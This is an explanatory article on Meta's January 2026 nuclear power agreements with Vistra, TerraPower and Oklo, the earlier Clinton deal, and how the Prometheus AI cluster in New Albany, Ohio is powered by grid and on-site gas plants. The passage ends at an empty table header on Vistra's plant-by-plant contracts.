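# Meta's January 2026 nuclear power deals with TerraPower, Oklo and Vistra

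## What did Meta announce in January 2026?

On 9 January 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced agreements with three American nuclear companies, Vistra, TerraPower and Oklo, to help power its AI data centers. Meta (2026) described the projects in *Meta Announces Nuclear Energy Projects, Unlocking Up to 6.6 GW* as "supporting up to 6.6 GW of new and existing clean energy by 2035". A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of one large reactor. Meta said the plants would feed the grids that serve its operations, including Prometheus, its cluster of AI computing buildings in New Albany, Ohio.

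The 6.6 GW is a maximum that combines plants at different stages. Meta is buying electricity from Vistra reactors that have run for decades. It is also helping to fund the development of the first fleets from TerraPower and Oklo, neither of which has yet run a commercial reactor. Axios' *Meta unveils nuclear deals with Vistra, TerraPower, Oklo* (2026) cautioned on the day of the announcement that it was still uncertain whether or when the new designs would be completed.

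### The three agreements

Vistra, a Texas company, owns gas, nuclear, coal, solar and battery plants and sells electricity to homes and businesses. Under 20-year contracts, Meta will buy 2,176 MW from two running nuclear plants in Ohio, Perry and Davis-Besse. It will also buy 433 MW that Vistra plans to add at those plants and at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania through uprates, which are licensed increases in the output of existing reactors. Vistra (2026) said the purchases would begin in late 2026 and reach the full amount in 2034. Its chief executive, Jim Burke, later said they would begin in December 2026 for Perry's existing output and December 2027 for Davis-Besse's, according to World Nuclear News' *Amazon and Meta agreements boost Vistra nuclear plants*.

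TerraPower is a reactor developer in Washington State that Bill Gates helped found. Its Natrium design is a 345 MW reactor cooled by liquid sodium, with heat storage in hot salt. According to TerraPower (2026), Meta will fund early development of two units, with delivery as early as 2032, and will hold rights to the energy from up to six more. These rights let Meta claim the energy if TerraPower builds the units, which is much weaker than an order for six reactors. The companies had not named a site for even the first two units, and the American Nuclear Society's *Meta's new nuclear deals with Oklo and TerraPower* judged the terms less developed than those of the Oklo deal.

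Oklo, a California company whose largest investors include OpenAI's Sam Altman, is developing a smaller sodium-cooled reactor plant called the Aurora powerhouse. It wants to build a group of them in Pike County, southern Ohio, starting as early as 2030 and growing to as much as 1.2 GW by 2034. Oklo said the agreement lets Meta pay for power years before delivery, and that Oklo can spend the money on nuclear fuel and the first phase of the project. In November 2026, Oklo (2026) reported that Meta's prepayment was supporting its purchase of enriched uranium from the fuel company Centrus.

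### Why Meta says it wants nuclear power

Meta made the deals mainly because it plans to build much more AI computing, which takes more electricity. It described nuclear power as clean, reliable and "firm", an industry term for supply that does not depend on the weather. It also argued that long contracts would help Vistra keep old plants open longer, and that a large customer's commitment would make it easier for Oklo and TerraPower to raise capital from others.

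Meta's other arguments for the deals were more political. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, spoke of thousands of skilled jobs in Ohio and Pennsylvania and of American leadership in AI. Meta also said it pays the full cost of the energy its data centers use so that other consumers don't, but whether that is true depends on how the regional grid divides its costs. The Trump administration was friendly to the project. *Meta to Invest in Nuclear Plants in Ohio, Pennsylvania for AI* (Seddiq, 2026) reported that Energy Secretary Chris Wright would appear with Meta at an event that day. *Meta to support 6.6 GW of nuclear across 3 companies* (Camacho, 2026) noted that Wright had previously sat on Oklo's board of directors.

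### Power, energy and the capacity factor

Announcements about power plants usually use megawatts (MW), a unit of power. Power is the rate at which a plant makes electricity or a customer uses it. Energy is the total amount made or used over a period of time, usually measured in megawatt-hours (MWh). A 1 MW plant that runs for one hour makes 1 MWh. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a million MWh.

To get from power to energy one has to know how much of the time a plant really runs. Reactors stop for refueling and repairs, wind turbines stop in calm weather, and solar panels make nothing at night. The capacity factor expresses this as a fraction: the energy a plant makes in a year, divided by what it would make at full power all year. Take a reactor of 1,000 MW with a capacity factor of 92%. A year has 8,760 hours, so the reactor makes

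1,000 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.92 = 8,059,200 MWh,

or about 8.1 TWh. The missing 8% is equivalent to 29 days at a standstill.

That assumption is close to what American plants achieve. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *U.S. nuclear industry* puts their average at 91% in 2025, higher than for any other type of power plant. The agency's figures for 2024, which the advocacy group SUN DAY (2026) reproduced, were 90.8% for nuclear, 34.3% for wind and 23.2% for large solar plants. At those rates, 1,000 MW of wind turbines would make about 3 TWh a year and 1,000 MW of solar panels about 2 TWh. A gigawatt of nuclear capacity therefore yields nearly four times as much energy as a gigawatt of solar, so comparing Meta's nuclear and solar deals by gigawatts alone would be misleading.

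Comparisons with households need similar care. CBS News' *Meta signs 3 deals for nuclear energy to power AI data centers* said 6.6 GW would meet the needs of about 5 million homes, using the rule of thumb that 1 GW serves 750,000 homes. Camacho's figure was 5.4 million. The estimates differ only because they are based on slightly different consumption per home. Both are based on the full 6.6 GW, which includes reactors that have not been built.

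Data centers draw power at all hours, so their demand resembles a reactor's output more than a household's consumption. Homes use most of their electricity in the morning and evening, and little at night. Training an AI model may keep thousands of chips working together for weeks, and the chips are so expensive that the owner loses money whenever they are idle. According to Power Magazine's *Meta Locks In Up to 6.6 GW of Nuclear Power*, Meta expects its future data centers to need larger and more persistent power supplies than its earlier ones, and it wants firm sources to complement wind and solar.

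Since 2020, Meta has matched its electricity use with purchases of clean and renewable energy, but this matching only compares totals. Extra solar energy at noon can offset, in the accounts, what the servers use at midnight, when another plant still has to supply the electricity. Nuclear contracts reduce this mismatch in timing but do not fully eliminate it, because a reactor produces nothing for weeks while it is shut down to refuel, and the data center then uses electricity from other plants.

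### Buying electricity on a shared grid

Meta's contracts with Vistra are power purchase agreements (PPAs), long-term contracts in which the buyer and seller agree in advance on the price, the quantity of electricity and the number of years. In one common type, the plant sells its electricity on the wholesale market, and the buyer and seller settle the difference between the market price and the agreed price. Suppose the agreed price is $80 per MWh. If the market price is $50, the buyer pays the seller $30, and if it is $100, the seller pays the buyer $20. The plant earns $80 either way, and the buyer is protected if prices rise. In another type, the buyer takes ownership of the electricity at an agreed point on the grid. Meta and Vistra did not specify in January which type they would use.

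A plant owner who knows the price for 20 years can invest in improvements whose payoff would otherwise depend on unpredictable electricity prices. Vistra gave this certainty as its reason for going ahead with the uprates and starting to plan license extensions at all three plants.

Every generator on a grid feeds the same network of wires, so a PPA cannot direct a particular plant's electricity to the buyer. Current divides among the lines according to their physical properties, regardless of the contracts, and nobody can trace electricity from Perry to a server in New Albany. Meters record how much each plant supplies and how much each customer uses, and the contracts determine who pays whom. Vistra said the electricity from its plants "will continue to go to the grid for all electricity users", and Burke later added that the plants would operate just as they do today.

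In the first years of the Vistra contracts, before any uprate comes into service, Meta buys power from reactors that already supply the grid, so its purchases add no generating capacity. Capacity grows only when Vistra completes an uprate or someone builds a new reactor.

PJM, the largest grid operator in the country, runs this grid. It manages the flow of electricity and the wholesale market in 13 eastern and midwestern states, including Ohio and Pennsylvania, and in Washington, D.C. About 67 million people live in the area, according to Hale (2026) in *Google signs billion dollar deal to expand nuclear power capacity*, an account of a later nuclear purchase by Google on the same grid. PJM owns no power plants. It tells other companies' plants when to run and keeps supply and demand balanced from moment to moment.

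PJM also runs a capacity market, a series of auctions that pay plants to be available when demand peaks. Customers fund these payments, which plants receive on top of what they earn for their energy. In the Vistra deal, Meta is buying both the energy and the capacity of the Ohio plants. Power Magazine cited a PJM forecast that data centers alone would add up to 30 GW of demand between 2025 and 2030, and Seddiq noted that politicians of both parties were attacking PJM over rising prices. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, had called PJM "broken" a month before, then welcomed Vistra's plans for Beaver Valley.

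### Permission to build and run a reactor

Even with funding and a customer, the owner of a commercial reactor in the United States needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to start it. The NRC is the federal agency that reviews each project's safety and environmental effects. A developer can apply first for a construction permit and later for an operating license, or for a single license that combines the two. The NRC also rules on uprates and on license renewals, which let a reactor run for another 20 years.

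For Vistra, this means filing more applications covering reactors that the NRC has overseen for decades. TerraPower and Oklo face a longer process. According to the Energy Information Administration (EIA), an NRC review can take up to five years, and construction another five or more. The 94 commercial reactors that the EIA counted as operating in March 2026 were about 44 years old on average, and the newest, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, entered service in April 2024. All of them are water-cooled, so neither the NRC nor the builders have much recent experience with commercial sodium-cooled plants.

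Latitude Media reported that neither TerraPower nor Oklo had a construction permit from the NRC at the time of the announcement, and called their timelines "aggressive, perhaps implausibly so". TerraPower was further along. The NRC had finished its safety evaluation of the first Natrium plant, in Wyoming, in December 2025, though that plant is separate from the units for Meta. Oklo had broken ground on a first reactor in Idaho under a pilot program run by the Department of Energy (DOE), which can authorize some test reactors itself.

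### What the companies kept private

The January announcements included capacities and dates for the three agreements but almost no dollar figures. CBS News reported that the parties had not disclosed the financial terms of any of them. The announcements left out the price per MWh that Meta will pay Vistra, the amount of its funding for TerraPower and the size of its prepayment to Oklo. They also left out the conditions under which Meta's rights to six further Natrium units would become a purchase, and what Meta would get back if a reactor was years late or never ran.

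The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that TerraPower and Oklo would need to invest more than $14 billion to deliver the first 690 MW of Natrium capacity and the 1.2 GW in Pike County, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Deals Need $14 Billion in New Reactors, BloombergNEF Says* (2026). This figure is the estimated cost of the reactors, not the amount Meta has agreed to pay.

The undisclosed terms also make it hard to tell who would pay for a cost overrun. Speaking "without knowing the terms of the deals", Eric Chung, a partner at the consulting firm West Monroe, told Power Magazine that the Vistra contract looked like a traditional power purchase agreement, but that Meta seemed to be taking on the risk of higher costs and delays in the other two deals. Chung worried that a large enough overrun could lead the companies to ask the Ohio and Pennsylvania legislatures for relief, and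 argued that Meta and its partners might then have to make parts of the agreements public to protect electricity customers.

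## How did Meta get from its 2024 request for proposals to these deals?

Meta's three nuclear deals came out of a request for proposals (a public invitation to bid) that the company announced on 3 December 2024. Until then it had bought renewable energy, with contracts for more than 12 GW worldwide, and in August 2024 it had added a geothermal deal of up to 150 MW. It had also tried and failed to get nuclear power for a single data center.

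### The site with the bees

In November 2024 the Financial Times reported that Meta had been negotiating with the operator of a nuclear plant to power a new AI data center, which Meta wanted to build next to the plant. The land turned out to be home to a rare species of bee, according to Confino's *Meta's plans to build a nuclear-powered data center for AI fell through* (2024). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told a company-wide meeting that the bees would have complicated the project, according to two people familiar with the meeting. The bees may have been only part of the reason the plan failed, although the headlines mentioned no other. The passages of the original article quoted in Slashdot's *Meta's Plan For Nuclear-Powered AI Data Centre Thwarted By Rare Bees* (2024) also mention other environmental and regulatory problems.

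Data Center Dynamics (2024) called Meta's request for proposals the company's second attempt to get into nuclear energy. This time Meta did not tie its plans to a particular site. A data center beside a reactor depends on one piece of land and on regulators letting it draw power there. Around the same time, federal regulators rejected an arrangement that would have let Amazon's data center next to the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania draw more power from the plant.

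### What Meta asked developers for

Meta's *Accelerating the Next Wave of Nuclear to Power AI Innovation* (2024) set a target of 1 to 4 GW of new nuclear capacity in the United States, with deliveries starting in the early 2030s. Developers could propose large reactors or small modular ones, which are meant to be made in factories and installed in groups. Meta wanted them to build several units of either type because it expected repetition to lower the cost.

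Developers had only until 3 January 2025 to apply and until 7 February to send initial proposals, according to World Nuclear News' *Facebook owner Meta seeks up to 4 GW nuclear capacity*. Meta's *Nuclear Energy RFP Qualification Intake* required applicants to sign a non-disclosure agreement before receiving the full request, and Meta alone decided who qualified. Most of what outsiders know about the terms comes from Meta's own summaries.

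Meta wanted developers that would get the permits for a plant, design it, finance it, build it and run it. However, Urvi Parekh, Meta's head of global energy, said in an interview for Axios' *Meta joins the nuclear-powered AI fray* (2024) that the company was open to sharing costs early in development as well as buying the power later. Both of the new-reactor deals in January 2026 include such early funding.

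Parekh also described Meta as "geographically agnostic" because the places where a developer could build fastest might not be near Meta's data centers. A spokesperson said the projects would support the company's data centers in general and that it had no set number of partners in mind, ESG Dive reported.

Meta's rivals Microsoft, Amazon and Google had instead each negotiated directly with particular companies (Camacho, 2024, *Meta joins Big Tech push for nuclear-powered data centers*). Analysts thought an open request could help Meta sort through the many kinds of reactor on offer.

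Meta's own reasons had more to do with how reactors get built. It said nuclear plants need more capital, take longer to develop, face more regulation and run longer than wind and solar farms. A reactor developer has to pay for site studies, engineering and licensing long before it has anything to sell. Meta concluded that it had to get involved earlier than with a solar farm. Parekh compared the situation to the early years of corporate renewable contracts, when developers needed to know that someone would buy their electricity. An open request let Meta compare projects at this early stage and look for a partner that could build in several places.

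By June 2025, Meta had received more than 50 qualified submissions to its request from utilities, developers and reactor manufacturers, with sites in more than 20 states (Meta, 2025). It had drawn up a shortlist of new projects and was in final discussions, which it hoped to finish that year.

### The Clinton agreement

Meta gave this update on 3 June 2025, in the post announcing its first nuclear purchase. The seller was Constellation, the country's largest nuclear operator. The agreement runs for 20 years from June 2027 and covers 1,121 MW from the Clinton Clean Energy Center, a single-reactor plant in Illinois that started commercial operation in 1987.

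Clinton had lost money for years, and its owner planned to close it in 2017. Illinois kept it open with zero emission credits, a subsidy funded by the state's electricity customers. According to Constellation's *Central Illinois Rallies to Celebrate a New Era* (2025), that program ends in May 2027, a month before Meta's contract begins. Constellation (2025) described the contract as a market-based solution that "essentially replaces" the credits. Under existing law, customers would have stopped paying for the credits in 2027 anyway, so the contract spares them only a possible new subsidy.

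The deal includes a 30 MW uprate. The 1,121 MW seems to include this, because *Constellation and Meta PPA*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner, puts the plant's capacity at 1,092 MW. The firm calls the contract a virtual power purchase agreement. Constellation will keep supplying the local grid, and Meta will buy the "clean energy attributes", the right to count the electricity as emissions-free in its own accounts. Meta counts these attributes toward matching its electricity use with clean energy. Meta disclosed no price.

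This was a change in how Meta justified its purchases. In October 2024 Meta had called additionality "a fundamental tenet" of its approach to renewable energy. Additionality means that a purchase leads to clean power that would not otherwise exist, and Meta pursued it by helping to add new projects to the grid. At Clinton only the 30 MW is new, less than 3% of the total. Meta now argued that keeping an existing plant open has "the same positive effect" as adding new clean energy. Joe Dominguez, chief executive of Constellation, which is restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island, made the same argument and asked why the country had let that reactor close.

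The argument works if the plant would otherwise have shut. That is plausible for Clinton, which had come close to shutting once and was about to lose its subsidy. But Constellation had already applied in 2024 for a 20-year license renewal, according to World Nuclear News' *Meta, Constellation sign 20-year clean power deal*, and the existing license ran only to April 2027. An owner can still close a plant after applying for a renewal, but the application suggests that Constellation saw a fair chance of running Clinton past 2027 before it announced a deal with Meta. Constellation cited an analysis by the consulting firm Brattle Group, which found that closing the plant would add more than 34 million metric tons of carbon emissions over 20 years. Meta can take credit for avoiding those emissions only to the extent that its contract kept the plant open.

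**Clinton's output is not part of the 6.6 GW.** Meta treated the Constellation agreement as separate from its request for proposals, and the three January deals account for the whole figure without it:

2.6 GW (Vistra) + 2.8 GW (TerraPower) + 1.2 GW (Oklo) = 6.6 GW.

Clinton is also on a different grid, run by the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), while Prometheus and the Vistra plants are in PJM. The confusion is understandable because Meta named Constellation alongside the other three companies when it called itself one of the most significant corporate buyers of nuclear energy in American history. With Clinton, the total is about 7.7 GW. The anti-nuclear group NIRS uses a slightly higher capacity for the plant and gets a total of nearly 7.8 GW.

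### How Meta chose the three companies

On its intake page, Meta asked for bidders with strengths in community engagement, development, permitting and execution. The spokesperson ESG Dive cited also listed experience with complex infrastructure, and the ability to deploy reactors safely on an accelerated timeline and then help run them reliably and economically for the long term. For the shortlist, Meta prioritized sites that could be developed quickly "with high degrees of certainty on execution and timeline".

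Meta has said much less about how the winners met these standards. In TerraPower's announcement, Parekh said only that the process had "identified leading developers of nuclear energy". Meta said it had learned how to better support nuclear projects during development, and had found companies that could help speed up construction.

TerraPower already had a first plant under way in Wyoming, and its chief executive, Chris Levesque, said the company had finished its design and established its supply chain. Oklo had bought more than 200 acres in Pike County, according to World Nuclear News' *Meta announces 'landmark' agreements for new nuclear*. Power Magazine traced Oklo's work with a local redevelopment organization there back to at least 2023.

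The timing of the new reactors is less certain. TerraPower had no announced site for Meta's reactors, and the NRC had denied Oklo's first license application in 2022, though the company could apply again. "We're very eyes-wide-open that the schedule is challenging", Parekh told the Wall Street Journal, according to Latitude Media, adding that it was important to be bold. These may still have been the most certain new projects on offer.

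Nobody outside the process can check this, because Meta named no losing bidders when it announced the shortlist or the final deals, and the non-disclosure agreements give bidders good reason to keep quiet. That makes Meta's choice of technology hard to interpret. Meta had invited proposals for large reactors, yet both of the new designs it backed are small and sodium-cooled. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies took this as a sign that big data center companies prefer "Gen IV" reactors (advanced designs that mostly use coolants other than water) and are willing to pay for them. They may be right, but Meta may also have received no credible offer to build a large conventional reactor by the early 2030s.

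### Why the largest firm purchase went to old plants

In 2024 Meta asked only for new generation. In the January deals, the eight possible Natrium units and Oklo's full campus would total about 4 GW, the top of the range in the request, but much of that is optional or at an early stage. The largest amount Meta firmly agreed to buy was the 2,176 MW from Perry and Davis-Besse, which were already running. Of the Vistra capacity, only the 433 MW of uprates fits the request for new generation.

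Meta presents all three agreements as results of the request. Vistra's inclusion is a little odd, because Meta had described its June 2025 shortlist as consisting of new nuclear projects and had kept Clinton, which was already running like Vistra's plants, separate. Meta did not say whether Vistra bid in the first round or joined the talks later.

Parekh said Meta chose a mixture because old plants might close and new ones need investment early. "There isn't a one size fits all approach", she said in Energy Connects' *Meta Signs Multi-Gigawatt Nuclear Deals for AI Data Centers*, a story from Bloomberg. Meta had already made the point about old plants in its case for Clinton in June 2025, when it said it had heard "from across the ecosystem" that existing plants could not stay open indefinitely without partners and investment. Plant owners are among those best placed to tell Meta this, and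 they gain from long contracts.

Vistra's plants had also been "on a path to retirement" as recently as 2020, according to Stacey Doré, the company's chief strategy and sustainability officer. By January 2026 they were in less immediate danger of closing than Clinton had been, because Vistra had since bought them and none of their licenses expired before 2036.

Outside observers put more weight on time and price. Meta expected Prometheus to come online in 2026, but the first new reactor would arrive in 2030 at the earliest. Bloomberg's story noted that data centers in general can be running far sooner than new reactors. A contract with an operating plant fills the gap, at least in Meta's accounts. Data Center Frontier's *Meta Builds a Nuclear Supply Chain for the AI Era* interpreted the deals as a sequence, with existing plants providing firm power in the near term, uprates and life extensions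 in the medium term, and new reactors after that.

TechCrunch's *Meta signs deals with three nuclear companies for 6-plus GW of power* attributes the move toward startups by Meta and its competitors to the limited number of existing reactors, which tend to be the cheapest source of round-the-clock power. If that is right, existing plants were the first choice, and buyers turn to new reactors when they need more power than existing plants have available.

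When Meta signed the Clinton deal, the consultancy Verdantix observed in *Nuclear Fallout* that the largest data center companies now wanted not only to add capacity but to lock in reliable supply, even if that meant buying the output of entire existing plants. It also warned that smaller companies, which lack the credit to sign such long contracts, risked being priced out.

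## What is Prometheus, and what powers it?

Prometheus is the AI computing cluster that Meta is building in New Albany, a suburb northeast of Columbus, Ohio. Mark Zuckerberg announced it on 14 July 2025 as the first of several very large data center projects and wrote that it was "coming online in '26", according to Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Will Build Gigawatt-Size Data Centers* (2025). When Meta named Prometheus in its January 2026 nuclear announcement, the first buildings were already running on electricity from other sources. By the end of 2026, the cluster's power came from the public grid and two new gas plants beside the data centers.

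### One cluster in many buildings

Meta's February 2026 engineering post, *Building Prometheus*, gives the finished cluster a capacity of 1 GW, spread over several data center buildings in one region. Meta wants it for the AI features in its products. According to *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*, from the newsletter measuredai, Meta also trains its Muse models there and uses the cluster for research on "superintelligence". The New Albany campus also supports Instagram, WhatsApp and Meta's advertising systems, so not all of its electricity goes to training AI.

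Training a large model requires many chips to share one job and constantly exchange results. Chips in separate buildings can do this only if the links between the buildings are very fast. Meta connects the buildings with a layer of network switches that it calls backend aggregation, which can carry 16 to 48 petabits per second between two regions (a petabit is a million gigabits). This lets buildings that get their electricity from different places work as one cluster.

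The chips are mainly from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. According to measuredai, one of Meta's designs puts 72 of them in a pair of racks that draws about 140 kilowatts, or nearly 2 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, even 100,000 chips would draw less than 200 MW, so the "tens of thousands" of chips mentioned in Meta's post must be a loose description or a count of only part of the cluster.

The research group Epoch AI tracks large data centers with satellite images, regulatory filings and a model that estimates computing power from the cooling equipment on site. Its *Meta Prometheus* (2026) calls the construction "ad hoc", a mixture of traditional buildings, tents and colocation facilities, where Meta rents space from another company. The tents are made of waterproof fabric on aluminum frames. Meta can put one up in months, while a traditional data center takes about four years. Rachel Peterson,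 Meta's vice president of data centers, presented this speed as the tents' main advantage in a LinkedIn post that Data Centre Magazine (2026) reproduced.

### How much of it is running

Epoch AI measures a data center by its IT power, the electricity the computers can draw, excluding cooling and other overhead. By this measure, Prometheus had 471 MW in operation on 31 August 2026. Epoch AI estimated its cost at $17.8 billion and its computing power at the equivalent of 536,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips.

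The first buildings began operating in September and October 2025, although the September date is an estimate based on when builders finished the roof. By 18 January 2026, nine days after Meta announced the nuclear deals, six buildings with a total of 368 MW were running. That total stayed the same until the summer, when the first four tents came into service.

The evidence for those tents is an infrared drone video, which showed hot roof vents on four of the six tents next to one of the gas plants and cooler vents on the other two. Epoch AI also worked out from the video that turbines rated at about 139 MW in total were running at the plant. It calculated that this was 69% of the plant's 200 MW, close to the share of tents in use. This match is weaker evidence than it seems because the plant has much more than 200 MW of machinery installed, but the hot vents are good evidence on their own.

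Epoch AI projected 676 MW for 30 November 2026, assuming that both gas plants would be fully working and would bring eight more tents into operation. The plants' builder reported them fully online in early November, but servers can take longer to install and test than turbines, so the 676 MW remains a projection.

Measuredai gives a target of 1 GW for Prometheus by the end of 2026. Whether Meta meets it depends partly on whether it counts the whole site's power or only the computers' (IT) power. Epoch AI finds that a data center's total power is usually 20% to 50% above its IT power. For 676 MW of IT power, the total would be about 810 to 1,010 MW, so Meta could come close to 1 GW by counting the whole site. Epoch AI expects the cluster's IT power alone to pass 1 GW in the third quarter of 2028, at a cost of $38.7 billion.

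### The gas plants beside the data centers

The gas plants are part of a project called Socrates. Williams, a pipeline company from Tulsa, Oklahoma, is building them through a subsidiary, Will-Power OH, and a Meta affiliate called Sidecat uses all the electricity. The plants are behind the meter, meaning their power goes straight to the customer next door without passing through the public grid.

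The Ohio Power Siting Board, the state body that approves large power plants, has authorized three of them:

- Socrates South, 200 MW, on 9 June 2025, as Power Magazine's *New 200-MW Gas-Fired Plant in Ohio Will Power Meta Data Center* reported. It occupies 20 acres of Meta's 740-acre campus, according to Gas Processing News' *OPSB approves construction of Licking County (U.S.) natural gas-fired power plant* (2025).
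- Socrates North, also 200 MW, in September 2025. It stands about 4.5 miles from Socrates South in the same business park. In the Ohio Power Siting Board's *OPSB authorizes construction of Licking County power plant* (2025), Governor Mike DeWine praised the project for bringing new generation online quickly.
- Socrates the Younger, 250 MW with 116 MW of batteries, in June 2026, according to Knox Pages' *OPSB authorizes construction of Licking County power plant* (2026). It was the fifth behind-the-meter gas plant that the board had approved in New Albany, Farm and Dairy's *Ohio Power Siting Board approves fifth natural gas power plant* noted.

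None of the three is connected to the grid. For Socrates South, the board made this a condition of its approval. The plant therefore cannot sell spare electricity to anyone else or draw on other power stations when a turbine breaks down.

This explains why Williams has installed so much equipment. Socrates South and Socrates North each have 15 gas turbines and 15 piston engines. The 30 machines at each site have a combined nominal rating of about 307 MW, and can still make 258 MW on a 95°F day, when turbines lose some of their power. Each plant is committed to supplying only 200 MW, so it can keep powering the tents while some machines are out of service. *Meta New Albany (Socrates)*, from the energy project tracking firm Cleanview, counted 45 battery containers at each site in satellite images. It estimated about 86 MW of storage per site by assuming that the containers were the same Tesla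 model Meta uses at another Ohio data center.

Williams (2025) said in its third-quarter 2025 results that it had expanded the scope of Socrates by about $400 million, to $2 billion. That is $5 million per megawatt of promised output for the first two plants. Meta has a 10-year agreement for the power, with an option to extend, according to Cleanview, citing a Williams earnings call.

Williams took about 17 months to bring the first two plants, which total 400 MW, from first approval to full operation. Construction of Socrates South began the month it was approved, and on 3 August 2026 Williams (2026) said it had completed the project's first phase on time and within budget. Three months later, Williams's chief executive, Chad Zamarin, said Socrates had come fully online ahead of schedule, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Williams Companies Beats Q3 2026 Revenue by 10%, Eyes Upper EBITDA Range*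 (2026).

Socrates the Younger will start later, in the second half of 2028, according to Argus Media's *Williams to supply gas, power to meet Ohio demand* (2026). The article puts its capacity at 340 MW, well above the siting board's figure of 250 MW. The larger figure may include spare machines, as the nominal ratings at Socrates South do.

### The connection to the public grid

The cluster's other electricity comes through AEP Ohio, the utility that owns the local wires. Its network is part of the PJM grid, but the utility can deliver only as much power as its lines and substations near New Albany can carry, even if power stations elsewhere in PJM could generate more.

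measuredai describes how Meta got around part of this limit. AEP Ohio had built a substation called Green Chapel for a semiconductor factory that Intel was planning nearby. Intel had contracted for up to 500 MW, then delayed the project, and now expects to start taking power in 2031. Meta bought 373 acres beside the substation in September 2025 and arranged to use some of the idle capacity from 1 January 2026 to 31 December 2028. The limit was 120 MW at first and rose to 250 MW on 1 April 2026.

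The terms protect AEP Ohio if Meta uses less power than it reserved. Each month, Meta has to pay for at least 85% of the contracted demand, which is 212.5 MW if the contract is for 250 MW. It also pays for four temporary power lines and their removal.

The temporary connection cannot be the cluster's only grid supply. It had not yet reached 120 MW in January 2026, when the six buildings that Epoch AI found running could draw 368 MW for their computers alone. Other connections are plausible because Meta has had data centers in New Albany for years, and some of the six buildings belong to other companies or stand on the older campus. But those older connections served a much smaller load in 2024, when the whole New Albany site used 521,217 MWh, an average of about 59 MW.

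It is less clear which buildings use the 250 MW. Six tents at the northern end of the site have no gas plant yet, and Epoch AI assumes they will stay idle until the Socrates the Younger plant starts in 2028. The temporary connection has the same capacity as that plant and ends just after the plant is due to start, so Meta may intend it as a stopgap for those tents. In that case Prometheus could reach its full size before 2028, a date Epoch AI itself describes as conservative. But Epoch AI saw no sign that the tents were running in August 2026, five months after the full 250 MW became available.

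### When the power is needed and when the reactors arrive

The table shows the cluster's growth alongside the dates for its gas, grid and nuclear supplies. Dates after 5 December 2026 are plans or projections.

| Date | Prometheus | Electricity supply |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | First buildings running | Grid |
| January 2026 | 368 MW of IT power | Meta announces the nuclear deals; temporary AEP Ohio supply begins |
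| August 2026 | 471 MW | Socrates South feeds the first four tents |
| November 2026 | 676 MW (projection) | Both 200 MW gas plants online |
| December 2026 | | Meta's purchases from Perry begin |
| December 2027 | | Purchases from Davis-Besse begin |
| Second half of 2028 | 1,022 MW | Socrates the Younger starts; AEP Ohio's temporary supply ends on 31 December |
| 2030 | | Earliest date for Oklo's first reactor |
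| 2032 | | Earliest date for TerraPower's first units for Meta |

The new reactors did not power Prometheus when it opened, and they will not power its expansion to full size unless the cluster falls years behind Epoch AI's projection. Even if Oklo meets its earliest date, its first reactor will start more than four years after the first buildings began operating. Meta's purchases from Vistra also begin more than a year after the cluster went into operation.

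It is harder to judge how Meta will power Prometheus after 2028. Meta will then lose the temporary supply, before any of the new reactors is due and three years before Intel expects to need the substation. Meta could extend the arrangement, get a permanent connection or rely more on gas. A new reactor in southern Ohio would add to the grid's supply but would not by itself give Meta a bigger connection in New Albany.

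### What it means to power a data center from 100 miles away

Perry and Davis-Besse are on the shore of Lake Erie, each at least 100 miles from New Albany, and nobody is building a line from either plant to the data centers. Meta's contract determines only who pays for what, as with any purchase on a shared grid.

The reactors are also in a different part of the grid. PJM divides its territory into transmission zones, which mostly follow the areas of the utilities that own the high-voltage lines. New Albany is in the AEP zone, and the two Vistra plants in Ohio are in FirstEnergy's. When the lines between zones are full, PJM has to run more expensive plants on the side that is short of power, which raises wholesale prices there. Of the projects with a known site, only Oklo's in Pike County shares a zone with Prometheus, as measuredai points out. Its power may therefore be a slightly better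 match for Meta's local costs.

The tents on gas power lack even this indirect link to the reactors, because the plants that supply them have no connection to the PJM grid. Epoch AI records about 154 MW of IT power for each set of six tents. Three sets will make up about 460 MW, or 45%, of the cluster's planned 1,022 MW. Meta can still match the tents' gas-fired electricity with nuclear energy in its yearly accounts.

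That could change in the 2030s. Cleanview notes that other buildings on the campus already use the grid and suspects that Meta will connect the tents to it when the 10-year agreement with Williams ends. Some of the new reactors might be running by then. Meta also has the option to extend the gas contract, and a plant that is already paid for is usually cheap to keep running.

**A comparison of yearly energy.** Measured over a whole year, the two Ohio plants make far more electricity than Prometheus is likely to use. The calculation needs a load factor, which is a customer's average demand divided by its maximum, and so the counterpart of a power plant's capacity factor. Epoch AI puts it at 60% to 80% for large AI data centers, because chips sit idle at times and equipment needs maintenance. At 70%, a cluster with a maximum demand of 1 GW uses

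1,000 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.70 = 6,132,000 MWh,

or about 6.1 TWh a year. This is nearly 12 times what the whole New Albany site used in 2024. Perry and Davis-Besse have a combined capacity of 2,176 MW, and at the 2025 average capacity factor for American reactors, 91%, they make

2,176 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.91 ≈ 17,346,000 MWh,

or about 17.3 TWh, nearly three times as much.

The result also holds under less favorable assumptions. If the gigawatt refers only to the computers, cooling and other overhead add the full 50%, and the load factor is 80%, then Epoch AI's 1,022 MW becomes a maximum demand of 1,533 MW. The cluster would then use 10.7 TWh a year, still well below the output of the two plants.

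Without the gas-powered tents, which can't use the grid, Prometheus has about 560 MW of IT power. If all of it uses the grid, with an overhead of 30% and a load factor of 70%, it needs about 4.5 TWh a year, roughly a quarter of what Perry and Davis-Besse make. Most of the electricity Meta is buying from the two plants will therefore have to count toward the tents or Meta's other data centers.

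## What is Meta buying from Vistra's existing plants?

Meta has contracted for all the electricity that Perry and Davis-Besse now produce, far more than Prometheus will use. It also agreed to buy the extra output Vistra plans to add at those two plants and at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania. That extra output depends on years of engineering work and on approvals from the NRC.

### The contracts, plant by plant

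The quantities for each plant come from Vistra's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a notice to investors filed on the day of the announcement, and the license dates come from its press release.

| Plant | Existing capacity | Existing capacity Meta is buying | Uprate Meta is buying | License runs to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
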